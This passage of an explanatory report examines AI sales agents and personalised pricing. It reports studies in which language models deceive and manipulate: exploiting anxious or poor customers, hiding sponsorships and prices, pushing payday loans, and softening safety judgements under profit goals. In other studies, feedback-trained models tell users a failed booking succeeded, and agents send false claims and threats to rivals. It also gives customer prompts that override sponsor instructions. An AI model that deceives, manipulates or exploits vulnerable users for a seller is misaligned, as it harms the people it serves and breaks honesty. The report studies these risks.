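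Because pushing a product is ordinary selling, Jiang and colleagues isolated exploitation by measuring how much the sales goal increased exploitative replies to each kind of customer. Among the open models, the increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers short of money than for those who said money was no issue, and 6.7 points larger for anxious customers than for calm ones. Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or lack of money to promote the firm's option. But customers with nobody to talk to fared no worse than others, and those who said they knew little fared slightly better than those who said they knew a lot.

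Two AI models labelled the replies, and two people checked 300 of them. The two people did not always agree on what counted as exploitation, but when they did, the AI labels matched theirs 96 per cent of the time.

So a firm's AI agent can exploit customers without being told to. But these instructions went further than the health retailer's, because they named an option that the model would otherwise have advised against. The customers were fictional, each received a single reply, and the models could change their advice but not the price. GPT-6.1-sol's result shows that a model can ignore such an instruction, but not whether it would sell well, because no model was asked to promote the option it already preferred.

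### Dearer flights and payday loans

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave models a milder instruction. Each model worked as an assistant on a flight-booking site, and its system prompt suggested favouring a few airlines that paid the site a commission. The model could recommend either a cheaper flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The researchers tested 23 models from the Grok, GPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families, several of which now have newer versions.

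Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 per cent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 per cent.

In another test, the customer asked to book with a particular airline that paid no commission. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. The researchers found no false statements about either flight. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65 per cent of cases on average, and in 21 per cent they hid prices that would have made the flight look bad. Older or weaker models did most of the price-hiding. Claude 4.5 Opus never hid a price, but it almost never disclosed the sponsorship.

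The models could guess a customer's wealth from details such as occupation. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight 64 per cent of the time to customers who seemed well off and 49 per cent to those who seemed poor.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on 12 models, ten of them open, and found the same tendencies. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, it also varied the commission and the customer's wealth. Raising the commission from 1 to 20 per cent changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points. Much of that increase came between $500 and $5,000, and a customer with $500 could hardly have paid for the more expensive ticket. Still, an agent maximising the site's income would have responded to the commission. GPT-3.5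 Turbo followed a general hint to favour sponsors, mainly with customers who could afford the more expensive ticket.

Wu and colleagues told ten models to promote companies that offer payday loans (short-term loans at very high cost), but only when this was necessary for the user's benefit. A customer in serious money trouble then described their problems and asked for advice. Nine of the models recommended the lenders more than 60 per cent of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus did so in at most 1 per cent of trials.

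In Maier and colleagues' version, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. These figures may be a little too high, because the researchers identified promotions by searching for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", which would also appear in a warning. They estimated from 30 replies that this inflated the count by less than 2 per cent, but that sample is too small to be sure.

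Poorer customers were therefore more likely than richer ones to hear about the cheaper flight, but they were also very likely to hear about an expensive loan. Someone who looked only at the flights would conclude that the models treated poorer customers well.

### Asking for a table

Maier and colleagues then added a short sentence to the customer's flight request. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

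| What the customer added | Ten open models | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

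The rates without an added sentence depend heavily on which AI model classifies the replies. For the open models, they ranged from 47 to 71 per cent on the same text. The rates with an added sentence varied by less than 5 percentage points.

The last request works at least partly because it specifies how the model should choose as well as what to list. It replaces the site's goal with the customer's, which fits the view that the objective is what matters. Changing the site's instructions was less effective. When Maier and colleagues told GPT-4o to serve only the customer, sponsored recommendations fell from 45 to 26 per cent. In Wu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 per cent of the time, even when instructed to put the customer first.

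A table of the shop's braces would not have helped the woman with back pain much, because if the shop sets prices for each visitor, the table would show her the prices it had set for her. Maier and colleagues did not try the added sentences with payday loans, and they doubt that people in financial distress can compare offers.

### Changing the goal and keeping the model

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) varied only the model's goal. The model played a financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products and read a report with an ambiguous warning. In one report, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator pointed out that the total was still below a threshold. In some trials, the instructions also told the model to maximise the company's profitability. The instructions warned against both needless alarms and missed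 risks, and never asked the model to play anything down.

In 3,600 trials, the profit instruction raised the share of judgements that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points. The share of replies that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4 to 60.5 per cent. More than 99 per cent of the models' written reasoning acknowledged the danger, so they had not overlooked it. With the profit instruction, they more often gave profit as a reason not to pursue the matter, and less often argued that an investigation would cost less than an accident.

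Four of the models were also tested with other goals. Risk-dismissing judgements rose by 8.3 points with a plain profit goal, by 9.7 with a growth goal, and by only 0.6 with a safety goal. A goal that combined profit with safety still raised them by 6.4 points, though this increase fell just short of statistical significance. A firm therefore cannot assume that adding safety to a profit goal will cancel the profit goal's effect.

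The main experiment covered eight models, and their developers have all since released newer ones. OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini shifted by more than 15 points, and DeepSeek-R1 by 12. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 and ByteDance's Seed 1.6 responded mainly to a version that listed the consequences of both kinds of mistake. Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 barely shifted. In a small follow-up, o4-mini's shift fell from about 20 points to 3 when it reasoned more.

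None of this involved customers, and every model flagged obvious danger, whatever its goal. But a sales agent also faces unclear cases. A customer's remark about back pain could be a reason to take more care or a sign that the customer will pay more, and a profit goal may influence how the agent interprets it.

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, tested how AI agents' goals affect a market where sellers can cheat. Car repair is one example, since the mechanic knows what is wrong with the car and the customer often cannot check. In each simulated market, GPT-5.1 played four sellers and four buyers, and each buyer had either a small or a large problem. A seller could cheat by providing a cheap treatment that would not work, providing an expensive one that the buyer did not need, or charging for the expensive one and delivering the cheap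 one.

Sellers told to care only about their own earnings tried to cheat when the rules allowed it, and so did sellers given no goal. In single transactions, cheating almost disappeared when the instructions told sellers to dislike unequal outcomes or to value everyone's gains. Every seller used the same model, GPT-5.1, so this difference strongly supports the idea that the objective matters. But the cheating by sellers given no goal suggests that training can't be relied on to keep a model honest by default. The instructions called the two sides Player A and Player B, so the model may have treated cheating as a legitimate move in a game.

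The kinder goals also caused problems. In single transactions, sellers who valued everyone's gains attracted buyers with ruinously low prices. Over repeated rounds, sellers who disliked inequality more often gave buyers an expensive treatment when a cheap one would have worked.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 models that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. The agents were told to run a profitable business, and their instructions did not mention honesty or deception. Of the 2,583 emails they sent one another, 12.6 per cent contained false claims (the most common problem), manipulation, threats or attempts to fix prices. The odds of such an email were about 1.6 times as high when stock was low. More successful models were neither more nor less likely to send them.

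*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) reports that every seller agent in a simulated online market planned to exploit the end of trading, when a bad reputation could no longer hurt it. The agents in both this simulation and the vending simulation turned to deception without being told to. However, the seller agents only planned fraud, and the vending agents sent their emails to rival businesses rather than customers.

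### Richer users and their own agents

The experiments by Priyanshu and colleagues are a problem for a simple version of the objective view, because the 13 agents worked for the buyer and had no goal of making a profit for a seller. Each agent could look at a fictional user's profile or emails, and recommended flights, health insurance plans or graduate programmes from a fixed list of 200. Prices were also fixed, so the agents could change what a user paid only by steering them towards particular options.

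Across 325,000 runs, eight of the 13 models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users than to poorer users who made the same request. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance, compared with $92 and $122 for GPT-5.5. On average, wealthy users saw flights that cost $85 more than those recommended by an agent that knew nothing about the user, while poorer users saw flights that cost $51 less.

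In this experiment, richer users paid more, which is the reverse of exploiting people in money trouble. They may even have wanted the more expensive flights, since a rich traveller might prefer business class. The experiment can rule this out only where users asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights to those users that averaged $336 for the wealthy and $128 for the poorer. With GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap was about $20. The agents rarely mentioned that there was a cheaper flight. Setting a maximum price in dollars nearly closed the gap for most of the stronger models.

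Blocking financial information was the only kind of blocking that reliably worked. It reduced gaps on flights, which had ranged from $92 to $198, to $17 or less. Agents that could see only emails still found clues about wealth. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could open only two emails, it chose the two about money in 97 per cent of trials, and its gap on flights was $175. With the whole inbox available, the gap fell to $91.

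These results also make it harder to say which models are well trained. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had both resisted So's profit instruction, yet here they recommended to wealthier users flights that cost $141 and $177 more. A retailer could choose a model for its good result on one test and find that it does badly on another.

Priyanshu and colleagues tested the agents with invented users and single requests. They did not try telling the agents to ignore wealth, which might have helped. The finding most relevant to the health shop is that the models readily used private facts to decide how much someone should spend. An agent working for a seller could use a customer's remark about pain in the same way, and would have an incentive to because its job is to sell.

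### Training on approval and sales

So far the researchers had given instructions to models that were already trained. A firm could instead keep training a model on the results it gets, which is closer to how the health shop's agent learned its prices.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win approval from simulated users. After each round of conversations, they made replies that had earned a thumbs-up more likely and those that had earned a thumbs-down less likely. In one setting, users told the chatbot they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs. Some approved of replies that encouraged them to give in, and their descriptions implied they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were like this, the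 model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

In another setting, the model learned to tell customers that a failed booking had gone through, because admitting the error brought bad ratings. The manipulative models often passed standard tests for flattery and offensive language. Adding safety examples to the training made little difference to the harmful behaviour. Using a second AI model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes the trained model learned subtler manipulation instead.

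This is the closest evidence that a model can find vulnerable people through reward alone. With a sale in place of the thumbs-up, the process looks much like the one at the health shop. But the researchers designed some simulated users to reward harmful replies and gave the model fairly obvious clues about who they were. Real customers would be harder to identify, and a newer model might respond differently to the same training.

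El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to compete for simulated customers. A 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, even when the models had instructions to stay truthful. An instruction to be honest may therefore fail if training rewards dishonesty. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) also reports strategic deception by bargaining agents and raises the same concern about agents that firms train to maximise financial returns.

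### A sales agent on 100 live websites

Most of these experiments measured what models wrote, not how people reacted, but there is evidence that people follow such advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 participants chose books. Of those who talked to a chatbot that promoted sponsored books, 61.2 per cent chose one, compared with 22.4 per cent of those who used ordinary search and the 20 per cent expected from random choice. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which advice from GPT-4o with a hidden objective raised the odds of choosing an inferior option at least fivefold, though participants still rated the adviser as helpful.

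The main counter-evidence comes from real shops. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested Javo, a sales agent trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations to prefer replies that moved customers towards a purchase. Tannenbaum is the founder and chief executive of the company that operates Javo, and the study had no independent statistical review. The trial included 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites between May and September 2026. The software randomly assigned most of them to Javo, to an agent built on GPT-5.2 or to no agent.

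Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0 per cent compared with no agent, and stayed within Tannenbaum's limits on returns, cancellations and complaints. Customers returned 4.0 per cent of orders and made 0.18 complaints per 1,000 visitors, compared with 4.1 per cent and 0.20 without an agent. Auditors found banned pressure tactics, such as invented shortages, in 0.01 per cent of the Javo messages they checked and 0.05 per cent of GPT-5.2's.

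The study suggests that a firm can train an agent to sell and still keep it within rules. Javo's training included 34,000 examples of constraints, such as never offering a discount that the shop had not approved. A version trained without these examples scored slightly higher than the full version on a sales test (7.13 out of 10, compared with 7.01) but lower on a test of following shop policy (58 per cent, compared with 73 per cent). During the trial, a filter also checked prices and offers before customers saw them.

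The same rules kept Javo from doing what worries critics of the health shop. It could make only approved offers, and it did not ask about or infer health or financial hardship. Tannenbaum did not report results separately for vulnerable customers, so the averages could hide harm to them. If 2 per cent of buyers were vulnerable, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, an extra one in four of them could return their purchases without raising the overall return rate by more than Tannenbaum's limit of half a percentage point. Returns and complaints would also not reveal harm to someone like the woman with back pain, who keeps her brace and never learns that others paid less.

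An ordinary sales test can't show a firm whether its agent is steering people, because it would count any extra bookings as a success. Liu (2026) suggests in *TourMart* that the same traveller be shown the same trip twice, once with a message from an assistant that has been told its commissions and once with plain facts. In a simulation of 143 borderline cases, the assistant's message raised acceptances by 7.7 percentage points. AI models played the travellers, so the figure may not apply to real tourists.

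### From advice to prices

None of these experiments had a language model set a price for one customer, see whether that customer bought, and use the result to set the next price. Jiang and colleagues studied customers in difficulty, but the models could change only their advice. Williams and colleagues let a model learn whom to manipulate, but rewarded it for approval from simulated users. Tannenbaum tested a model on real customers, but froze it before the trial and restricted its offers. The evidence here is good that sales and profit goals can produce steering, concealment and softer judgement, but it does not yet include an agent in commercial use that has learned by itself to charge sick people more.

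A model that gives slanted advice might still refuse to charge someone more for being ill, because the surcharge is easier to recognise as wrong. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never promoted payday loans but did not disclose sponsorship, so models may be better at refusing obvious harms than at avoiding omissions. If so, training is less likely to stop a model from withholding a coupon than from openly adding a surcharge.

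A retailer could also divide the work between two systems. A language model would talk to customers and pass on a short note, such as "needs delivery by morning", and a separate bandit algorithm would learn what customers with that note are willing to pay. The woman would still pay $60 even if the language model were honest in every conversation. The model's training would protect her only if it made the model refuse to pass on the note, which is unlikely when the request is simply to summarise a customer's needs.

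## What is known about real use, and what exposure costs a firm

Nobody outside the companies that set prices knows how common personalised pricing is. The FTC wrote in its draft policy of August 2026 that the extent of the practice "is not well understood". A practice counts as documented if the firm has admitted it or a regulator has found it in the firm's records. Outsiders can prove that prices differ by comparing the prices they see, but they can rarely prove why. Software vendors' claims about their own products and allegations that a firm denies are weaker evidence.

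As described earlier, British insurers charged more to customers who were likely to renew, and ZipRecruiter set prices based on answers to a form. These documented cases show that personalised pricing can be profitable, but not how many ordinary shops use it.

### What pricing suppliers told the FTC

In July 2024, the FTC ordered eight companies that supply pricing software or advice to describe what they sell. FTC staff published their first findings in January 2025, using documents from six of the eight. Together, the six had at least 250 clients, including grocers, clothes shops, and health and beauty retailers. Some clients, such as online casinos and lease-to-own marketplaces for people who struggle to get credit, had customers who may be easy to exploit.

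The figure of 250 covers clients of all the tools, and the staff did not say how many of them used tools that personalise prices. Some tools set one price for a whole group of stores, while others chose a discount for a single shopper. Some suppliers disputed that their tools were meant for individual prices. Several claimed to raise clients' revenue by 2 to 5 per cent, but part of that could come from better store-wide prices.

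FTC staff gave several examples involving people under pressure. In one, a health-supplies company promotes stress-relief supplements to homeowners whose area is flooding. In another, a betting site notices that a visitor is about to leave and shows a pop-up of popular matches. Both examples are hypothetical. The FTC said it could not publish real cases because it had to protect the suppliers' trade secrets, so readers cannot tell whether any client has done these things.

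Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said that retailers "frequently use" personal information to set tailored prices, but the staff document supports only the claim that they could. Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who had voted to start the study, voted against publishing the findings. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he objected to "hypothetical use cases rather than robust factual findings" and accused the Democratic majority of rushing the findings out before President Trump took office.

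Ferguson became chair days later. The FTC stopped taking public comments on surveillance pricing less than a week after asking for them (Retail Brew, *New FTC chair shuts down public comment on retailers’ surveillance pricing*, 2025), and Ferguson later closed the study. *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the FTC now says it "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" from the study. This is harsh but largely fair, because the study questioned the firms that sell the tools, not the shops that use them.

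### The orders to nine companies

On 28 October 2026, the FTC (2026) began a new inquiry into companies that set prices themselves. It ordered Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart to explain how they set prices and, where they use gig workers, how they set pay. The companies must describe the data, tools and procedures they use.

Each company has 45 days from receiving its order to respond, so the answers are due around mid-December 2026. James (2026) reports in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that the inquiry has produced no findings yet and that the FTC has not said when it will publish any. An order to supply information is not an accusation of breaking the law. The House Oversight Committee (2026) told the FTC in September that the committee was running its own investigation.

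The new inquiry should provide better evidence than the old one. But the FTC is using the same legal power, with the same duty to protect trade secrets, so it may learn exactly how one airline sets its fares but be able to publish only a general description.

### The same groceries at different prices

The most thorough outside test so far involved Instacart, an American grocery-delivery company. Groundwork Collaborative, a think tank that campaigns on prices, ran the test with the consumer organisation Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union, and described it in *Same Cart Different Price* (2025). In September 2025, 437 volunteers took part in five sessions. In each session they chose the same shop, put the same 18 to 20 items in their baskets at the same time and sent in screenshots. The researchers could use the results from 193 volunteers.

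Shoppers saw more than one price for 74 per cent of the items. Where prices differed, the highest was on average 13 per cent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 per cent. At one Safeway supermarket in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79. The price of a whole basket varied by about 7 per cent. Groundwork calculates that this amounts to roughly $1,200 a year for a family of four, but a family would pay that much extra only if it always saw the higher prices.

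Personal data did not seem to explain the differences. Prices did not vary meaningfully with shoppers' age, race, gender or income. Shoppers fell into a few groups whose members saw identical prices, as they would if software had assigned them to test groups. Fourteen volunteers who shopped from the same room had similar results, so location was not the cause. Instacart confirmed that it ran price tests for ten retailers and said it assigned shoppers at random, which makes this a documented case of A/B testing.

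Sellers also learn about price elasticity from random tests. Instacart's chief executive told investors in 2024 that its pricing algorithms helped find the products on which customers were more sensitive to price. The health shop's agent similarly finds which types of customer are more sensitive to price. Instacart had also advertised that its pricing software could use age and household income in experiments, though nothing in the test suggests that it did.

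The test could easily have missed a surcharge on vulnerable people. If one shopper in 50 had paid more because of an illness, the 193 volunteers would have included about four such people, or fewer than one per store. The researchers did not ask about illness or debt. The volunteers also had to be comfortable with video calls and screenshots, which may have excluded some of the people easiest to exploit.

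The researchers also found discounts that looked larger to some shoppers than to others. At a Safeway in Seattle, a box of crackers cost everyone $3.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.93, $5.99 or $6.69, so the apparent discount ranged from 33 to 40 per cent. Instacart added that brands advertising on its platform may use data on shoppers' behaviour to set discounts. Personal data could therefore still affect what someone pays, through a coupon.

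### Air fares, a car park and low batteries

Delta uses software from the Israeli company Fetcherr to help set fares. Its president, Glen Hauenstein, told investors in July 2025 that the software priced about 3 per cent of domestic flights and that the airline aimed for 20 per cent by the end of the year. Critics concluded that Delta was setting a separate fare for each passenger. After three senators complained, Delta replied that it had never used individual prices based on personal data and did not plan to. It said the software worked with aggregated data.

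In December 2025, members of the U.S. Senate (2025) wrote to the FTC about Fetcherr, citing the company's article on dynamic pricing and its hopes of expanding into hotels, cargo and finance. An article about dynamic pricing is not evidence of personalised pricing. Delta's use of AI is documented, but it is still only alleged that the airline charges each passenger a personal price.

Target's case involved the location of customers' phones. In 2019, the Minneapolis television station KARE 11 reported that a television cost $499.99 in Target's app at the far end of the car park and $599.99 inside the shop. Target said the app switched from online prices to in-store prices when a customer arrived. In 2022, the company paid $5 million to settle a lawsuit by California district attorneys, who alleged that customers in the car park saw lower prices than those in the shop (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to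 bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*). Because the case was settled, no court ruled on the allegation. Customers who have already walked into a shop are less likely to go elsewhere, so an agent that maximised profit might well learn to charge them more, whether they were rich or poor.

In the allegation most like the case of the woman with back pain, a whistleblower from a major ride-hailing company said its app charged people more when their phone batteries were low, because they might have no other way to get home. New York's city council cited the whistleblower when it voted in November 2026 to ban surveillance pricing.

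Keith Chen, Uber's head of economic research, said in 2016 that people with low phone batteries were more willing to accept a high fare, but that Uber did not use this to set prices. In 2023, the Belgian newspaper *Dernière Heure* requested the same trip on two phones. The one with 12 per cent battery showed a fare of €17.56, and the one with 84 per cent showed €16.60. Uber again denied that battery level affected fares. A single pair of quotes can't show whether it did, because fares change constantly with demand.

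Smalley also describes a test of hotel websites by a San Francisco news outlet. Its reporter found that rooms in New York cost more when the browser's location was set to San Francisco than to Phoenix or the Midwest. If the websites used location as a proxy for income, they were charging more to people with higher estimated incomes.

| Case | Kind of evidence | Did personal data affect prices? | Did vulnerable customers pay more? |
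|---|---|---|---|
| British insurers | Documented | Yes | Those who paid high premiums were less likely to understand insurance |
| ZipRecruiter | Documented, in an experiment | Yes | Not studied |
| Pricing suppliers | Vendors' claims | The tools allow it | Hypothetical examples only |
| Instacart | Documented tests and an outside test | No sign of it in item prices | Not studied |
| Delta | Documented use of AI, alleged personal prices | Delta denies it | No evidence |
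| Target | Outside test and a settled lawsuit | Phone location, allegedly | No evidence |
| Low phone batteries | Allegation and one small outside test | Uber denies it | Yes, if the allegation is true |

Among the documented cases here, only the British insurers charged higher prices to people who were easier to harm. Those customers were easier to harm because they understood insurance poorly, not because they were ill or in debt. Nobody has documented a retailer charging someone more for being in pain, but hardly anyone has looked, so the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that it does not happen.

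Neil Saunders, a retail analyst interviewed in Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026), doubts that personalised pricing is widespread among mainstream retailers but thinks it is becoming more common. Marketplace went further in its introduction, telling online shoppers that they were increasingly unlikely to see the same price as everyone else. Neither claim came with figures.

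### Why outsiders find it hard to detect

A shopper sees only one price, and if it is different an hour later, dynamic pricing may have changed it for everyone. To rule this out, testers have to check the same product at the same moment, as the Instacart volunteers did. Even then, a difference could come from a random price test or from the cost of serving different places.

Showing that the seller responded to a personal trait is even harder. The best test would use pairs of shoppers who differ in only one respect, such as whether they mention pain in the chat. Testers would need many pairs, because the seller might also be varying prices at random. New accounts would not work well if the seller relied on years of purchases. Real customers have that history, but they differ from one another in many ways.

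Testers who compare only list prices would also miss any differences that selective coupons create. They would need to know who received which offers.

The shop could find out much more easily. It has a record of every offer, and it could replay old conversations to the agent without the remark about pain and see whether the price changed. Unlike the public, a regulator can demand such records.

### Amazon's refunds and Instacart's retreat

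In September 2000, members of an online forum for DVD fans noticed that Amazon was charging them different prices for the same discs. One reported that a price fell from $26.24 to $22.74 after he deleted the cookies that identified him to the site. Amazon said it was testing random prices that did not depend on who the customer was. Its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, called the test a mistake, and the company refunded 6,896 customers an average of $3.10 each. The refunds came to about $21,000, a tiny sum for Amazon, so any serious harm was to its reputation.

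Instacart had offered price tests to retailers since 2023, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). It ended them on 22 December 2025, less than two weeks after Groundwork and its partners published their results. It would not say how many customers the tests had affected. In its announcement, Instacart admitted that it had fallen short of some customers' expectations and promised that people buying the same items from the same store at the same time would now see the same prices.

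Customers probably did object. In a September 2025 survey by Groundwork's partners, 72 per cent of people who had used Instacart in the past year did not want it to charge users different prices for any reason, James reports. But the company was also under political pressure. According to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, at least 12 members of Congress wrote to Instacart or the FTC, a senator proposed a ban, and Reuters reported that the FTC was investigating. Instacart had also just agreed to refund $60 million over separate accusations about delivery charges and subscriptions. It may have feared regulators more than losing customers.

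The company ended only some of its experiments. It told Consumer Reports that retailers and brands could still test promotions and discounts on its platform, which can amount to charging customers different prices.

### How people react when others pay less

Psychologists and marketing researchers have often asked people what they think of unequal prices. A 1986 study by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler described a landlord who learns that a tenant has taken a job near the house and is unlikely to move, and so raises the rent by an extra $40 a month. Ninety-one per cent of respondents called this unfair. Like the landlord, the health shop's agent charges more to someone who has little choice but to pay.

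How fair customers think prices are also depends on how the seller chooses whom to charge more. The FTC quotes experiments by Anna Priester and colleagues (2020), in which people judged prices based on an individual's personal information less fair than prices set for broader groups. Kelly Haws and William Bearden (2006) found that people thought it less fair to charge two customers different prices than to change a price over time. An agent that learns to price each visitor separately therefore risks more anger than a shop with a student discount, even if the price differences are the same.

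These studies measured opinions, and people who call a price unfair may still pay it. Anderson and Simester's field experiment is better evidence of what exposure costs, because it found that customers ordered less after seeing that they had missed a discount. But those customers had missed only an ordinary price cut. A firm could lose more orders if customers learned that it had exploited their illness, and fewer if they had nowhere else to shop.

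### Whether a hidden practice can damage a reputation

A firm that cares only about profit would compare the gain from the practice with the expected cost of getting caught. In Example A, separate prices earn the health shop an extra $1.25 per visitor, or $1.25 million a year if it has a million visitors. If the chance of exposure is 5 per cent a year, the practice is profitable unless exposure would cost more than $25 million, about two and a half times what the shop would earn in a year at a single price. If the chance were 50 per cent, a loss of more than $2.5 million would make the practice unprofitable.

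Reputation therefore restrains pricing best where customers can easily compare prices. Amazon and Instacart both sold standard products to many people, who could compare what they were charged for identical items. Both companies said their prices were random, and the test supports this in Instacart's case, so publicity ended two practices that were probably less harmful than a surcharge on people in pain. The woman with back pain got her price in a private chat, for a brace she needed that night, and she is unlikely to discuss it with other buyers.

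Companies can also face public anger over practices they haven't adopted, as with the false rumours about Walmart's shelf labels. Smalley reports that campaigners have long accused the supermarket chain Kroger of surveillance pricing, which it has always denied. If customers suspect every shop equally, a shop gains little by treating them fairly. It could gain more by making a promise that outsiders can check. For example, volunteers could test Instacart's promise of equal prices by repeating the original experiment. A promise not to use health data would be much harder to check.

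Whistleblowers can reveal practices that customers cannot see, as one claims to have done about phone batteries. But they have to know about the practice first. The health shop's agent learned the surcharge by itself, so perhaps nobody on the staff could report it.

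## Which existing laws a firm can break without meaning harm

Suppose a customer types "I'm in pain and behind on rent" into the health shop's chat and asks for a brace by morning. The agent withholds the $20 coupon that it sends to ordinary visitors, then offers her an instalment plan with later fees that she underestimates. Many privacy, consumer and discrimination laws could apply even though nobody at the shop planned this, because a firm can break them without meaning harm. But each law has its own conditions, and some laws don't cover her case.

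### What she expected when she mentioned her pain

People tell a shop assistant that they are in pain so that they get the right product. Under the theory of contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004, using that remark to set a price can violate privacy even if nobody outside the shop learns of it. Privacy, in this theory, means that information is used and shared in ways that suit the setting where someone disclosed it. For example, patients expect a doctor to pass their test results to a specialist, but not to their employer.

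Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. Only the terms differ from what this customer expected, because she mentioned her pain to get help and the agent used it to estimate how much she would pay.

A sceptic could reply that bargaining has its own norms, and that market traders have always been free to hold out for more when they hear that a buyer is desperate. If personalised pricing became common, customers might come to expect it, and a theory based on expectations would then give little reason to object. Nissenbaum answers this by judging a new practice partly by whether it serves the purpose of the setting. Personalised pricing can fail that test in a chat about braces, because customers who learn to hide their pain will get worse advice.

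### Health data and automated prices in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law, and Britain kept a similar version after Brexit. Under one of its rules, which is close to Nissenbaum's idea, a firm that collects personal data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. The firm also needs a legal ground for using the data, such as the customer's consent or its own "legitimate interests", and must treat the customer fairly and openly.

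The GDPR protects the two halves of her message differently. "I'm in pain" is health data, one of the GDPR's "special categories", so the shop would normally need her explicit consent to use it for pricing. "Behind on rent" is ordinary personal data. The shop could argue it has a legitimate interest in using it to raise profit, but would have to weigh that interest against hers.

These rules may still apply if the shop infers her pain from other data. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that the name of a person's partner can be special category data, because it can reveal sexual orientation. In 2024, it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription and may be for someone else. A back brace is not a medicine, so this ruling does not settle the shop's case. But an agent that uses night-time searches to work out who is in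 pain is producing information about health. British courts may take these rulings into account but do not have to follow them.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have a legal or "similarly significant" effect on a person. European privacy regulators have advised that a personalised price can have such an effect if it is high enough to keep someone from buying, and that repeatedly showing advertisements for high-interest loans to people in financial difficulty can too. By that standard, losing a $20 coupon probably does not count, but the instalment plan might.

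Splitting the work between a chat model that writes a note and a pricing program that reads it might not protect the shop either. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the restrictions on automated decisions but kept tighter limits on those that use health data.

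### A gambler's consent in the English courts

A gambling case has tested how far privacy law protects a vulnerable customer. RTM, a problem gambler whose name the courts withheld, used Sky Betting and Gaming (SBG) between 2017 and 2019. The Court of Appeal's *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026) describes how SBG placed cookies on his devices or browser, built a profile of him and sent him targeted marketing. He received two marketing emails a day on average, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025). RTM later overcame his problem and sued, arguing that the marketing had made him gamble and lose more.

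SBG replied that RTM had consented. He had clicked "accept and close" on a cookie banner in April 2017, and SBG's records showed that he opted in to marketing that July. They also showed that when SBG asked customers to consent again in 2018, he ticked boxes confirming he had read and accepted the new terms and privacy notice. RTM said he had not read the notice, and that if he ticked anything, it was to make the material go away.

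In January 2025, the High Court ruled for RTM. Mrs Justice Collins Rice considered what he had actually understood and wanted, whether he had freely chosen not to inform himself, and what evidence SBG had of his consent. She found that his gambling problem impaired his choices so much that he did not consent freely enough. She accepted that even the best system for collecting consent would sometimes fail with problem gamblers, and held that the firm had to bear that risk. Under this ruling, a firm could have broken the law even if it had good procedures and did not know that a customer was vulnerable.

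The Court of Appeal overturned the ruling on 21 April 2026 and held that consent is objective. A firm must show that the customer did something that signified agreement, such as ticking a box, and that this agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Courts should judge consent from the communications between the two sides and the general nature of their relationship, without asking what was in the customer's mind.

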